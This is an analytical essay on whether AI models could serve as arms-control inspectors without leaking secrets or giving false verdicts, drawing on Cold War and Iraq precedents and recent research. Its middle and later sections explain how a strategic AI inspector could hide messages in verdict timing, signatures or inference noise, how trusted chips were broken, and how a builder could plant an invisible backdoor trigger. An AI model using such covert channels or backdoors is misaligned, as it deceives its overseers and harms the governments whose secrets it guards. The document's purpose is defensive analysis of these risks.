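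The cameras did what Iraq had agreed to. The harm came from a government that had supplied staff and equipment and used them for its own purpose. But the commission itself had also eavesdropped on Iraqi officials, with help from several governments, to learn how they were hiding weapons. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, their targets included the security organisations that the inspectors had been studying. Iraq did not let the commission back in. The UN body that replaced it put inspectors on the UN payroll instead of borrowing them from governments. This weakened the inspectors' ties to their home countries, but it could not make them forget what they knew.

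An AI inspector would have no home government to return to, but someone has to build it, and that supplier could add a way to spy. This happened with the relays in Iraq, which passed as monitoring equipment because Iraq had no chance to certify them.

Iraq also wanted to hide a weakness that no inspector could have kept secret. It had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but Saddam Hussein continued to obstruct the inspectors. After his capture, he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about American retaliation for keeping the inspectors out. Because the limit was zero, even a bare finding that Iraq had complied would have shown Iran that it had none of these weapons. Under a limit of 200 missiles, a finding of compliance can conceal weakness, since the country may have far fewer than 200.

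Inspectors still face accusations of spying, as shown by Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear plants. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later. Iranian officials and news agencies accused the IAEA of passing secrets to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists Israel had killed. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, replied that its reports could not have been a basis for military action. In July Iran suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left the country. The accusations continued into 2026.

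Nobody has published proof that the inspectors gave Israel the names, and Israel had other ways of finding them, since it stole much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. But Iran has an obvious reason to worry about future visits, because an inspector's record of what survived in a bombed plant also shows how much damage the bombing did. The agency reports its findings to the 35 governments on its board, and those reports soon reach the newspapers.

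An AI inspector that gave only verdicts could report that all of Iran's enriched uranium was accounted for without saying where it was, which would remove some of this danger. It would not have helped with the finding of 12 June, which was itself a verdict. Iran's leaders say that finding gave the country's enemies a pretext, and a verdict of "violation" from an AI inspector would have given those enemies the same pretext.

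### How much secrecy explains

Soviet policy on satellites helps separate fear of spying from other motives for refusing inspection. The Soviet Union at first called American reconnaissance satellites illegal, but dropped the objection in 1963 and never explained why. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* points out that satellites became a main source of data for American targeting, just as aircraft would have been under Open Skies. Moscow was now tolerating the exposure it had refused in 1955. SIPRI thinks the most likely reason for the change is that Soviet leaders saw how much they would gain from satellites of their own. American officials also said nothing in public about what the satellites could see, which probably made them easier to accept.

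Once satellites could count missile launchers, the United States stopped asking for on-site inspection of them, and in 1972 it signed the first limits on long-range missiles with the Soviet Union. Shearer calls this the breakthrough. The timing suggests that the demand for inspectors had been a real barrier. But relations had also improved by then, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, so it no longer had a weakness to hide.

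The barrier continued to affect what the agreements covered. They limited launchers rather than warheads, so both countries could put several warheads on each missile, and did. Shearer argues that the counting rules encouraged this, and that putting several warheads on each missile made war more likely in a crisis because one incoming warhead could now destroy several on the ground. He thinks a verifiable limit on warheads would have reduced the temptation.

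In these cases, fear of spying explains what agreements left out better than it explains why governments failed to agree at all. It probably prevented a limit on warheads in 1972 and a broader right of inspection in 1987. It also contributed to the failure to reach a complete test ban, but clumsy bargaining and weak domestic support on both sides seem to have mattered at least as much. Political will best explains the timing. Khrushchev wanted a treaty in the summer of 1963 and Gorbachev wanted several after 1985, and both reached agreements with the inspection technology they had.

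An AI inspector would therefore have been most useful to governments that already wanted an agreement but could not find a safe way to check the parts that mattered. It would have done little to help Baruch and Gromyko in 1946, because they disagreed about who should give up what first.

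## Whether an AI inspector can be kept from leaking

Even a government that wants an agreement will turn away an AI inspector that could leak its secrets. The secrets could leak through the inspector's verdicts, through information hidden in the messages that carry the verdicts, or through the computer the inspector runs on.

### How much a yes or no reveals

Information theorists measure an answer by how much it can surprise whoever receives it. If the inspecting side thinks the chance of a "no" is p, then a yes-or-no verdict carries, on average, this many bits:

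H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 the verdict carries one bit on average, the most a yes-or-no answer can. Suppose "no" means that a site is breaking the agreement, and the inspecting side expects that answer 1 percent of the time. A "no" would be surprising and carry about 6.6 bits, while a "yes" would carry only about 0.014. The average, weighted by how often each answer occurs, is about 0.08 bits.

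Small amounts add up. An inspector that reported every day on each of 200 sites would give 73,000 verdicts a year.

| Expected share of "no" verdicts | Bits per verdict | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 73,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 34,200 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 5,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 830 |

The 5,900 bits in the third row amount to about 740 characters of plain text. An honest inspector would reveal much less, because a site that complied one day will nearly always comply the next. Everything it revealed would be about compliance, which the host has agreed to disclose.

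The figure matters more if the inspector is dishonest. An inspector that chose its verdicts to spell out a secret could send at most 5,900 bits a year while answering "no" only 1 percent of the time. That would take about 730 accusations, and an honest host would soon protest. But because a single false accusation could be made on any day at any of the sites, its date and place could carry up to 16 bits to a receiver who knew how to read them. Ten bits are enough to identify one missile silo among 1,024.

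An honest inspector could also give away the silo in ten answers if the inspecting side could choose the questions. Even one question can be too specific. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) describes a way to prove that a secret system obeys a published rule, and warns that if only one possible system fits the rule, anyone who can check the proof could in principle work out the system. The cryptography does not prevent this. A treaty question such as "Does the host have exactly 64 missiles, 16 at each of these four bases?" would have the same problem.

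An inspector's failure to answer can also reveal information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a method in which AI systems argue over a question to help someone judge it. It finds that a series of accurate exchanges can still disclose a lot, and recommends counting what people can learn from exchanges that break off. An inspector that can answer "yes", "no" or "records insufficient" can send up to 1.6 bits per answer. If it sometimes crashes, the crash is a fourth possible message, which raises the limit to two bits.

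### Lampson's confinement problem

In 1973 the American computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer gives confidential data to a program that belongs to someone else. The program has to read the data without revealing it to its owner. But the owner needs to know how much to charge, and the program could hide information in the exact amount. It could also leave traces in storage that other programs can read, or vary how heavily it uses the computer in a way other programs can detect. Lampson called a path not meant for communication a covert channel.

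He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested limiting how much a channel could carry if it could not be closed. He also pointed out that a customer generally sees no sign of a data leak, unlike wrong results, which the customer at least has as evidence.

In Lampson's terms, the host of an arms inspection is the customer, the AI inspector is the program, the inspecting side is the program's owner and the verdict is the bill. The host is better off than Lampson's customer in one respect, because a filter can restrict the verdict to one of two words, while a bill can be for almost any sum. But the verdict's timing and the signature needed to show that it is genuine could both carry extra information.

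### Simmons's discovery

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, discovered the problem with signatures while working on treaty monitoring. By his account, in 1978 the United States was considering a scheme that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Sensors in the silos would send reports, each with an authentication code that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

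An authentication code is a string of extra digits that the sender computes from the message with a secret key. A forger is very unlikely to guess a valid code. Simmons realised that if several codes are valid for the same message, the sender's choice among them can carry a second message. A choice between two codes carries one bit, and a choice among 1,024 carries ten, which would be enough to identify the silo.

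The hidden message uses up some of the protection against forgery. With a code of 20 binary digits, or bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing the only valid string. If 1,024 strings are valid instead, the sender can hide ten bits in the choice among them, but the forger's chance rises to one in 1,024. The report still looks normal to anyone without the key, and detecting the hidden message can be as hard as breaking the cipher. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The first ones could carry only a couple of bits, but he later described ways to hide a couple of hundred in widely used digital signatures.

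The historical background is less certain than the mathematics. In the blog post *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol*, Schmeh (2018) notes that Simmons wrote his account about 20 years after the events, partly from notes he no longer understood. One of Schmeh's readers, who seemed to know Cold War missiles well, doubted the treaty story. Schmeh also reports that the US National Security Agency thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice.

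Messages can be hidden in an AI model's output in a similar way. The chips that run these models do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small differences in how they do so can change the output. Two runs on the same records may therefore give slightly different outputs even when nobody has tampered with them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that a cheat could hide messages in these differences and blame them on noise. Statistical checks can limit the size of such messages but can't eliminate them. The paper proposes reporting enough about each calculation for someone else to reproduce the output exactly, so that any mismatch fails the check.

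A host could use this method to repeat an inspection on a second machine and compare every digit before releasing the verdict. The two sides would also need a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, which would close the channel that Simmons found. The comparison would not catch a model built to choose its verdicts dishonestly, because both machines would give the same verdict.

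### When one bit is enough

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a small leak could do a lot of damage if the sender can choose what to leak, although Lampson hoped it would do only a little. A capable AI system could work out which single fact would hurt the host most, whereas an ordinary program that leaks one bit doesn't select it for the harm it would do and might reveal only whether an invoice number is odd.

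The receiver could often work out the same fact independently, so the message would not need any bits to identify its subject. Game theorists call an obvious choice of this kind a Schelling point. For example, two people who have to meet in a strange city but can't contact each other may both think of the main railway station.

In 1961 the obvious fact to leak was whether the Soviet missile force was large or tiny. An honest verdict on whether the Soviets were within a limit of 200 launchers would have kept this secret, but a single extra bit from the inspector would have exposed Khrushchev's bluff about its size without revealing where any missile was.

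Schroeder de Witt makes a theoretical argument and reports no experiment. The argument shows that limiting the number of bits an AI inspector can send doesn't rule out a leak, but it leaves open how likely the inspector would be to leak. An inspector that can send only its verdict could send a secret only by giving up the true verdict. If "no" were the signal that the host's force was tiny, the inspector would have to accuse an honest host and set off an investigation. The danger is greater when the secret travels alongside the verdict, as in Simmons's codes, because the verdict can then remain true.

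Schroeder de Witt accepts that a limit on bits still limits harm if the designer can establish any one of three facts. One is that the sender is not strategic, meaning it does not choose what to send for its effect. A neutron counter meets this condition, as does a short program that both sides have read. Nobody can yet show that a large AI model meets it, because nobody can fully describe how such a model will behave. The two sides could choose a model too weak to plan, but it might also be too weak to judge a vaccine laboratory's notebooks. Better AI would help the host watch for leaks, but Schroeder de Witt expects it to help the sender more, since planning and understanding other people help with covert signalling as well as ordinary work.

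The guarantee also holds if sender and receiver have too little in common to settle on the same damaging fact. An AI inspector is unlikely to meet this condition. If it keeps no memory and accepts no new instructions, it cannot learn what its owner currently wants to know, but any model that can read military records can infer that a rival would want to know where the missiles are. A rival that trained the model could also have taught it a code.

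The remaining condition is that the channel carries fewer bits than it would take to reveal the most damaging fact. The two sides can calculate whether this holds. Suppose the inspector gives one verdict a month covering every site, for a total of 12 bits a year, and a dishonest inspector could somehow use all of them to leak secrets. The sizes of the secrets below are illustrative.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time needed to send it |
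|---|---|---|
| Whether the missile force is large or tiny | 1 | 1 month |
| Which of 1,024 silos holds a particular missile | 10 | 10 months |
| Which 100 of 1,000 silos hold missiles | About 464 | About 39 years |
| A one-megabyte file on a warhead's design | 8 million | About 670,000 years |

A tight limit on verdicts thus protects a warhead design almost perfectly and a list of missile positions quite well. It does little to protect a secret that fits into one bit, such as whether the missiles are on alert. The host can protect some of these secrets by removing them from the records before the inspector reads them, as Drexler proposed. This does not work when the inspector has to check the secret itself. To judge whether Khrushchev had more than 200 launchers, an inspector would have had to know that he had only about six.

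### The first working prototype

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built the first working version of the design that Shumailov and colleagues had outlined. They ran three small AI models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, on protected Intel and Nvidia chips. The models answered questions about a private document, named the categories that several parties' private collections had in common, and answered questions from a private database.

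Running the model on a protected chip did not stop it from revealing secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He added two defences. First, they trained the model to withhold marked items even when an opposing program disturbed its internal calculations to make it reveal them. Second, after training, another AI model read every answer before release and rewrote any that seemed to leak. The system also padded every answer to a fixed length while it was being computed, so that an observer could learn nothing from how long the model took.

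They then attacked the system with questions designed to extract the marked items. The table gives the range across the three models and counts paraphrases as leaks.

| Task | Answers that leaked without the defences | Answers that leaked with both defences | Fall in general test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 59–100% | 1–3% | 0.6–5.3 points |
| Categories in common | 49–100% | 2–4% | 2.1–4.7 points |
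| Questions about a database | 80–100% | 0–3% | 2.4–4.5 points |

With both defences in place, between 1 and 5 percent of answers still leaked when the model was asked to describe or spell out the items indirectly. The special training sometimes increased leaks. On the database task, it raised one model's leak rate under indirect questions from 67 to 89 percent, and the second model then cut the rate to 5 percent.

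The defences lowered scores modestly in most cases. The largest drop was in finding common categories, where one model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The defences also made the system slower. A model took two or three seconds to answer a question about a document. The check added nearly nine seconds, and a rewrite added 29 more. For the database task, the system read every record for every batch of questions, so that nobody could tell from its memory use which record mattered. Duddu and He say this would be impractical for more than 100,000 records.

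Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, which may be fair for business use. But for an arms inspector writing 73,000 free-text reports a year, a leak rate of 3 percent would mean about 2,200 leaks, though ordinary reports would probably leak less often than ones produced under attack. This is a good reason to restrict an inspector to answering "yes" or "no", since a filter can then block every name and place without having to recognise them.

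Their figures are also a lower limit on leakage. An automatic tool marked the secrets by looking for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If the tool missed a secret, the training did not protect it and the test did not count its release as a leak. The model that judged whether an answer leaked by paraphrase was of the same type as the one that had checked the answers before release, so it may have missed the same leaks. And a failed attack does not prove that every other attack would fail. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding a question that causes a leak from certifying that leakage stays within a limit for every permitted question, and a host would want that certification.

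A host could not rely on the model's own discretion either. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten AI models play sellers negotiating over an invention. Falsely telling the models that they were running in a protected environment raised their average disclosure from 0.30 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. All ten disclosed less when a simulated security check failed, but a model can judge its surroundings only by what somebody tells it.

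Duddu and He designed their system to resist participants who ask malicious questions and a computer owner who tries to read the data. They assume that everyone trusts Intel and Nvidia. They do not consider models deliberately built to leak, or attacks that read secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Daley mentions other recent work that measured and reduced disclosure in six narrow verification tasks, but says it does not show that a whole inspection system could withstand a hostile state.

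Relying on the chips' security is a serious weakness when an opponent holds the computer. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. The attack extracted secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD chips, including the keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestations. A host with one of those signing keys could make a different program look like the agreed inspector. If the computer were on the inspecting side's territory, a similar attack might expose the host's records.

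Some researchers would therefore avoid chips that both sides have to trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the American research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes recording a data centre's network traffic and repeating some of its calculations on separate machines. Cross-checks between the machines and physical monitoring of the equipment would replace trust in a manufacturer.

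*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from an Oxford research group, describes a gateway that would remove hidden signals from network traffic, including those in its timing and in the labels attached to each message. The gateway would use passive parts to split the light in optical cables, and both sides would help generate any random numbers it needed so that neither could choose them. The designers expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their gateway is for monitoring AI data centres, but something like it could also stand between an AI inspector and the outside world.

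### What the countermeasures cost

The simplest precaution is to fix the questions in the treaty, so that both governments can study each one for what its answer might reveal. But if a new kind of weapon appears, the two sides have to negotiate a new question.

Limiting the number of verdicts reduces the capacity of every channel that depends on them. At 200 sites, switching from daily to monthly verdicts cuts the maximum from 73,000 bits a year to 2,400. But less frequent inspections give a cheat more time between them. The two sides could reduce this problem by letting the inspector read records continuously and report monthly, but it would then have to store what it had read until it reported.

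A delay between the inspection and the verdict protects secrets that go out of date, such as the position of a mobile launcher, but not the location of a silo, which doesn't change. The delay also makes the verdict less useful as a warning. Daley points out that if a monitoring system detects a forbidden AI training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, it provides information but no warning.

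The inspector could pool its findings and give one verdict for all 200 sites. Twelve pooled verdicts a year carry at most 12 bits and do not reveal which site caused a "no". But pooling also combines the errors. If the inspector wrongly accused each honest site 1 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, a pooled verdict on 200 honest sites would be wrong about 87 percent of the time. To bring that down to 5 percent, the inspector could make no more than about one false accusation in 3,900 site checks. After a pooled "no", the two sides would also have to find the site responsible, which could take eight more yes-or-no answers for one site among 200.

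Adding randomness to the inspector's verdicts could also limit leaks. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) notes that a checking procedure can leak information through its decision to accept or reject, even if it sends nothing else. The paper uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that any one record has little effect on the chance of each answer. This is useful for statistics about thousands of records, but awkward for an accusation against a government. If an inspector reversed one verdict in twenty at random, monthly checks of 200 compliant sites would produce about 120 false accusations a year.

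The host could also see each verdict before the inspecting side does. It could confirm that the message contained only a permitted word, compare it with the result from a second machine, and send it on at a fixed time so that the timing revealed nothing. But the host would then learn of an accusation before its accuser did, and could use the time to move evidence or disable the machine. The treaty might discourage this by treating a missing verdict as a "no", though an ordinary breakdown would then count as an accusation. The host would also have no reason to stop a "yes", the answer it wants, even if a dishonest inspector had chosen it to pass on a secret.

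## Whether the verdicts would be right

An inspector that leaked nothing would still be useless if its verdicts were often wrong. Nobody has published a test of an AI inspector on a real weapon or in a real weapons laboratory. The closest is a Chinese study of nuclear warheads, which was done entirely in computer simulation.

### The Chinese warhead study

Zero-knowledge inspection has so far needed a reference warhead. The inspecting side can't be sure that the reference is a real warhead, the host worries that measuring it will reveal its design, and it only helps to check other warheads of the same type. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a state laboratory, proposed replacing the reference warhead with a neural network, a program that learns from examples.

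In their simulation, a source fires neutrons at the object under test. The neutrons split some of its uranium-235 atoms, which release more neutrons, and these pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes before reaching 1,024 bubble detectors. Plastic rods fill 60 percent of the holes, in a random pattern that the host chooses and keeps secret. The wall keeps the detector counts from following the object's shape, so they no longer show that it is round. The rods always fill the same share of the holes, so they weaken the signal by about the same amount whatever the pattern, and the network can still learn to tell whether the object contains enough uranium.

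Lyu and colleagues trained the network on simulated warheads, including a simplified design that has been public since 1990. They also simulated fakes by lowering the uranium's enrichment, removing some of the uranium or replacing it with lead. The network outputs a 1 if the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium for a chain reaction and a 0 if it does not.

Both states would help build the network. The host would declare its nuclear material, and the inspecting side would model it under the host's supervision. The two sides would then run the simulations, train the network and seal it together. On the day of an inspection, the inspecting side would choose rods and detectors from a numbered stock, and the host would build the wall. The inspectors would then switch on the neutron source and feed the counts to the network. Neither side would have to accept a finished machine from the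 other, which is the study's most useful idea for anyone designing an AI inspector.

The study does not show how well the network works. Lyu and colleagues claim "good discrimination accuracy" in the summary but give no figure in the article, so a reader cannot tell how often the network would pass a fake or reject a genuine warhead. They tested no physical equipment and simulated only uranium, although many warheads contain plutonium. Kowitt and colleagues, who cite the study, did test their circuit on real uranium plates.

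A neural network may also be unnecessary for the job. In the simulated examples, the fakes gave off noticeably fewer neutrons than the warheads, so adding up the counts might have been enough to tell them apart. Both sides could check a rule like that by hand. Lyu and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

Loose pieces of uranium also pass as a warhead if they have the right enrichment and there are enough of them. Lyu and colleagues intended this, arguing that a network that can't distinguish a warhead from a heap of the same material can't be revealing the warhead's design. That is a reasonable argument about secrecy, but it means a pass shows only that enough uranium of the right enrichment is present. That may be all the inspecting side needs if a treaty requires the host to account for its weapons-grade uranium. If the treaty requires the host to dismantle 500 warheads, the host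 could present 500 containers of loose uranium, pass every test and keep the warheads.

Newspapers described a much more finished system. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector*, a Malaysian reprint of a South China Morning Post article, reported "extremely high accuracy" and "millions of virtual nuclear components". The study gives no figure for either. The article also described a wall "erected" in front of a "real warhead", but both existed only in the simulation. TASS, the Russian news agency, repeated all of this. The Star did acknowledge that the scheme still had to win over Chinese military leaders and foreign governments.

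### Why more rounds help less than they seem to

The Star also reported that several rounds of random checks could bring the odds of deception to "nearly zero". The study's figure of one in 65,536 after sixteen rounds is the same as for the bubble detectors, but it comes from a story about a locked door in a tunnel, which illustrates zero-knowledge proofs in general.

Those odds hold only when a new random choice in each round decides whether a bluffer fails. In the Chinese scheme, the pattern of rods changes from round to round, but the training is meant to make the network ignore it. So a fake that fools the network with one pattern will probably fool it with the next.

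Suppose the network passes one fake in twenty. If every mistake is due to chance, such as an unlucky scatter in the neutron counts, a fake will pass two rounds one time in 400 and sixteen rounds practically never. If the network instead always passes one kind of fake in twenty, that kind will pass all sixteen. A cheating host would also choose its fake deliberately. Having helped to train the network, it could train a similar one at home and try out fakes until one passed. A second check that would fail for different reasons, such as measuring gamma rays instead of neutrons, is more useful.

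Some evidence suggests that training on simulations causes lasting errors of this sort. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) trained five kinds of neural network to recognise 32 radioactive isotopes from their gamma rays. Networks trained on about a million simulated measurements identified only 74 to 82 percent of real ones correctly. Networks trained on real measurements scored 100 percent, so the task itself was easy. Training each network ten times from different starting points hardly changed the scores. This suggests that the errors came from the difference between simulation and reality rather than from chance during training, although similar scores don't prove that the networks failed on the same measurements.

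Training on real data recovered much of the lost performance. When the networks also trained on real measurements that were not labeled by isotope, the best method for each network raised its score to between 89 and 94 percent. In an earlier experiment, Lalor, Adams and Hagen raised one network's score from 75 to 96 percent with just 64 real measurements that were labeled by isotope (*Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, 2024).

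For a warhead inspector, the real measurements would have to come from real warheads. The host would need to supply them, and the inspecting side would need some reason to believe they were genuine. Lyu and colleagues might therefore have to bring back the reference warhead to train the network that was supposed to replace it.

### How consistently models answer

A model that reads laboratory notebooks would probably be built from a general-purpose one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general-purpose models on 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

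These errors were mostly occasional lapses, since the same five models scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. An inspector could reduce such lapses by judging the same records several times and taking the majority answer, which would help less against a well-chosen fake. Making the model give exactly the same output every time would not help, because it would also repeat its mistakes.

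Across all 18 models, about 73 percent of the wrong answers came from questions about what a picture showed. Longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test of 2,876 questions on visual tasks such as counting objects and following their movements, also found models weak at things that people see easily.

The 86 percent figure is not an estimate of an arms inspector's accuracy. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. They also tested the models without tools. A specialised inspector would answer a few fixed questions, leave the counting to ordinary software and, in a laboratory, work mostly from text. The finding is more relevant to an inspector that has to judge photographs of missile launchers or look through a robot's camera.

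It also bears on the choice of model. One model that Kelly and colleagues tested got only 19 percent of the groups right consistently. A host worried about leaks might prefer a model too weak to plan a hidden message, but the inspecting side might then get an inspector whose answer depended on the layout of the page. Before signing anything, the two states could test for this by giving the inspector the same mock laboratory many times, with the notebooks in a different order or the same facts in different words, because judging each laboratory only once would miss the problem.

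### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate inspector will raise mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the host is breaking the rules in 10 of 1,000 inspections, and the inspector detects 95 percent of violations but wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest sites. On average, it will catch 9.5 violations and raise 49.5 false alarms in the 990 honest inspections. Only 16 percent of its roughly 59 alarms will be real.

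The false-alarm rate makes most of the difference, as the table shows for the same 1,000 inspections.

| Honest sites wrongly accused | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1.0 | 91% |

A "yes" from the same inspector would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time, largely because 99 percent of the sites were honest to begin with.

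Inspecting again after every alarm would remove most of the false ones if the errors were independent. At the 5 percent rate, a second inspection would then leave about nine real alarms and two or three false ones, so 78 percent of the remaining alarms would be real. But the errors may not be independent. An honest laboratory may have set off the alarm because its records really do look odd, for example because a flood destroyed three months of notebooks, and the inspector will find them just as odd the second time.

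The two sides could also tell the inspector to accuse only on strong evidence, and otherwise to answer "records insufficient". This would reduce false alarms, but a laboratory with something to hide could keep poor records and get that answer every time, unless the answer also had consequences.

### What happens after a "no"

Suppose the inspector reports a violation at the vaccine laboratory and then erases its reasons, as the design requires. The director can't explain the missing notebooks because nobody can tell him that the verdict depended on them. The accusing government has no evidence to show other governments, which have to decide whether they trust the machine. In October 1962, by contrast, the American ambassador to the United Nations showed the Security Council aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

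A guilty host would call the verdict a false alarm. At the 5 percent rate, five alarms in six would be false, so friendly governments could believe the host in good faith. Experts couldn't settle the dispute by checking the evidence themselves, as they can with the physical measurements that Fujimoto and Benz describe. The accuser would then demand to see the laboratory, and the host would object that this was spying. Using an AI inspector would have postponed that argument until the two governments trusted each other least.

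One way out is to release the evidence in stages. The two sides would first repeat the inspection on a second machine, in case the first was faulty. The inspector would then show its reasons to the host alone, and the host could supply the missing notebooks or explain what had happened to them. If the verdict was still "no", the inspector would tell the other side only which rule the host seemed to have broken. Next, a small neutral panel would read the few passages that mattered. People would visit the laboratory only if the panel couldn't settle the question.

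If the host's explanations cleared nine false alarms in ten, about five honest sites in every thousand inspections would have to show anything to the panel, instead of about fifty. But a guilty host would also learn what had triggered the alarm, and could invent a more convincing explanation.

Releasing evidence in stages is impossible if the inspector has already erased it. The host could keep a sealed copy of the records and the inspector's reasons, and the inspecting side could hold a cryptographic commitment to them, which would expose any later change. Both sides could destroy what they held once the period for disputes had passed. The inspector would still erase everything it held, but the host would have to guard one more file of secrets.

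### Managed access under the chemical weapons treaty

The last stage, a visit by people, has a detailed precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector for the treaty, explains that a member with doubts about another can ask it for clarification. The first member can also demand a "challenge inspection". The Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that this may take place at any suspected site on the other member's territory, declared or not.

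The rules are meant to protect both sides. According to the treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accuser must say which rule it thinks the host has broken and give the basis for its suspicion. No citizen of either country may join the inspection team, although the accuser may name an observer. The host has to let the team into the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Meanwhile, the team can watch the exits and inspect vehicles as they leave.

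Once the inspectors are inside, the host may limit what they see, an arrangement called managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can ask the inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. It can also restrict the chemical analysis of samples to whether they contain substances on the treaty's lists or the traces they leave. This last restriction is close to what an AI inspector would do, since it reveals only whether those chemicals are present, while a full analysis might reveal a company's secret process.

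In return, a host that hides something must make "every reasonable effort" to show its innocence in another way. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. Inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable and go further only as necessary. They may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

An agreement on AI inspectors could adopt the host's duty to offer other proof. A host that removed pages from the records before the model read them would have to convince the inspector in some other way that the pages were harmless. The AI inspector could also make up for a weakness in the chemical treaty, which gives the host at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the country and then up to 108 hours more. In five days, the host could rewrite a notebook. But if the AI inspector had already read the notebook, and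 the other side held a commitment to its contents, the visitors would notice any change.

These rules have never been tested in a real challenge inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty, trains its staff for challenge inspections every year. But the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records that no member has requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. Governments have preferred missions arranged case by case, in Syria, Britain and elsewhere. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members still hadn't told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their territory.

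After a suspected chemical attack in Syria in 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have used their right to demand a challenge inspection instead. Governments probably hesitate to do so because the demand is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and may face a challenge in return.

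An AI inspector might make it easier to follow a confirmed "no" with a visit. If a treaty made the visit automatic, no government would have to make the accusation itself, and an honest host could accept the visit as routine. This could work only if false alarms were rare, because otherwise most visits would be to honest hosts.

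## Whether a rival could check an inspector it did not build

Suppose China accepted an American AI inspector, perhaps one based on the system that the United States has offered to develop for the Biological Weapons Convention. Chinese officials would fear that it might send Chinese secrets to Washington, or that it might give false verdicts, accusing honest Chinese laboratories or excusing American ones that broke the rules.

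Certification addresses the first fear, and authentication addresses the second. For the box with two lamps, each side makes one of these checks. But if two powers use the same inspector on each other, each is sometimes the host and sometimes the inspecting side, so China would have to make both checks on one American machine. Even as the host, China would care whether the verdicts were true, because a false accusation could bring sanctions or an attack.

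Leaks are the easier problem, because the host can contain a machine without understanding it. A metal enclosure, a filter and fixed reporting times would limit what the inspector could send, even if its builders had designed it to spy. No filter can stop false verdicts, because a false "yes" looks exactly like a true one. To rule those out, Chinese engineers would need to know how the model reaches its answers.

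### Why tests cannot clear a model

An engineer can test a simple circuit part by part, as with the 500 or so components of the analog barrier, and a programmer can read a short program line by line. Longer programs are harder to vet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that people found more than a thousand security flaws in recent years in Linux, an operating system with millions of lines of code, even after decades of scrutiny. They are more hopeful about stripped-down systems with tens of thousands of lines. A large AI model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, and a reviewer can't approve or reject them one at a time because a single parameter means almost nothing by itself.

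The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour. Testing will reveal a common mistake sooner or later, but it can miss a backdoor, because the builder chooses when the backdoor acts. Suppose an American laboratory could get the answer "no violation found" by putting a particular twelve-digit number on an invoice. At a thousand mock inspections a day, Chinese testers would need about 2.7 million years to try every number, even if they knew to look at invoices.

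In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. A perfect test record therefore can't prove that a model has no backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, even full access to the parameters would not reveal the backdoor. The proof does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has planted an undetectable one in a large language model.

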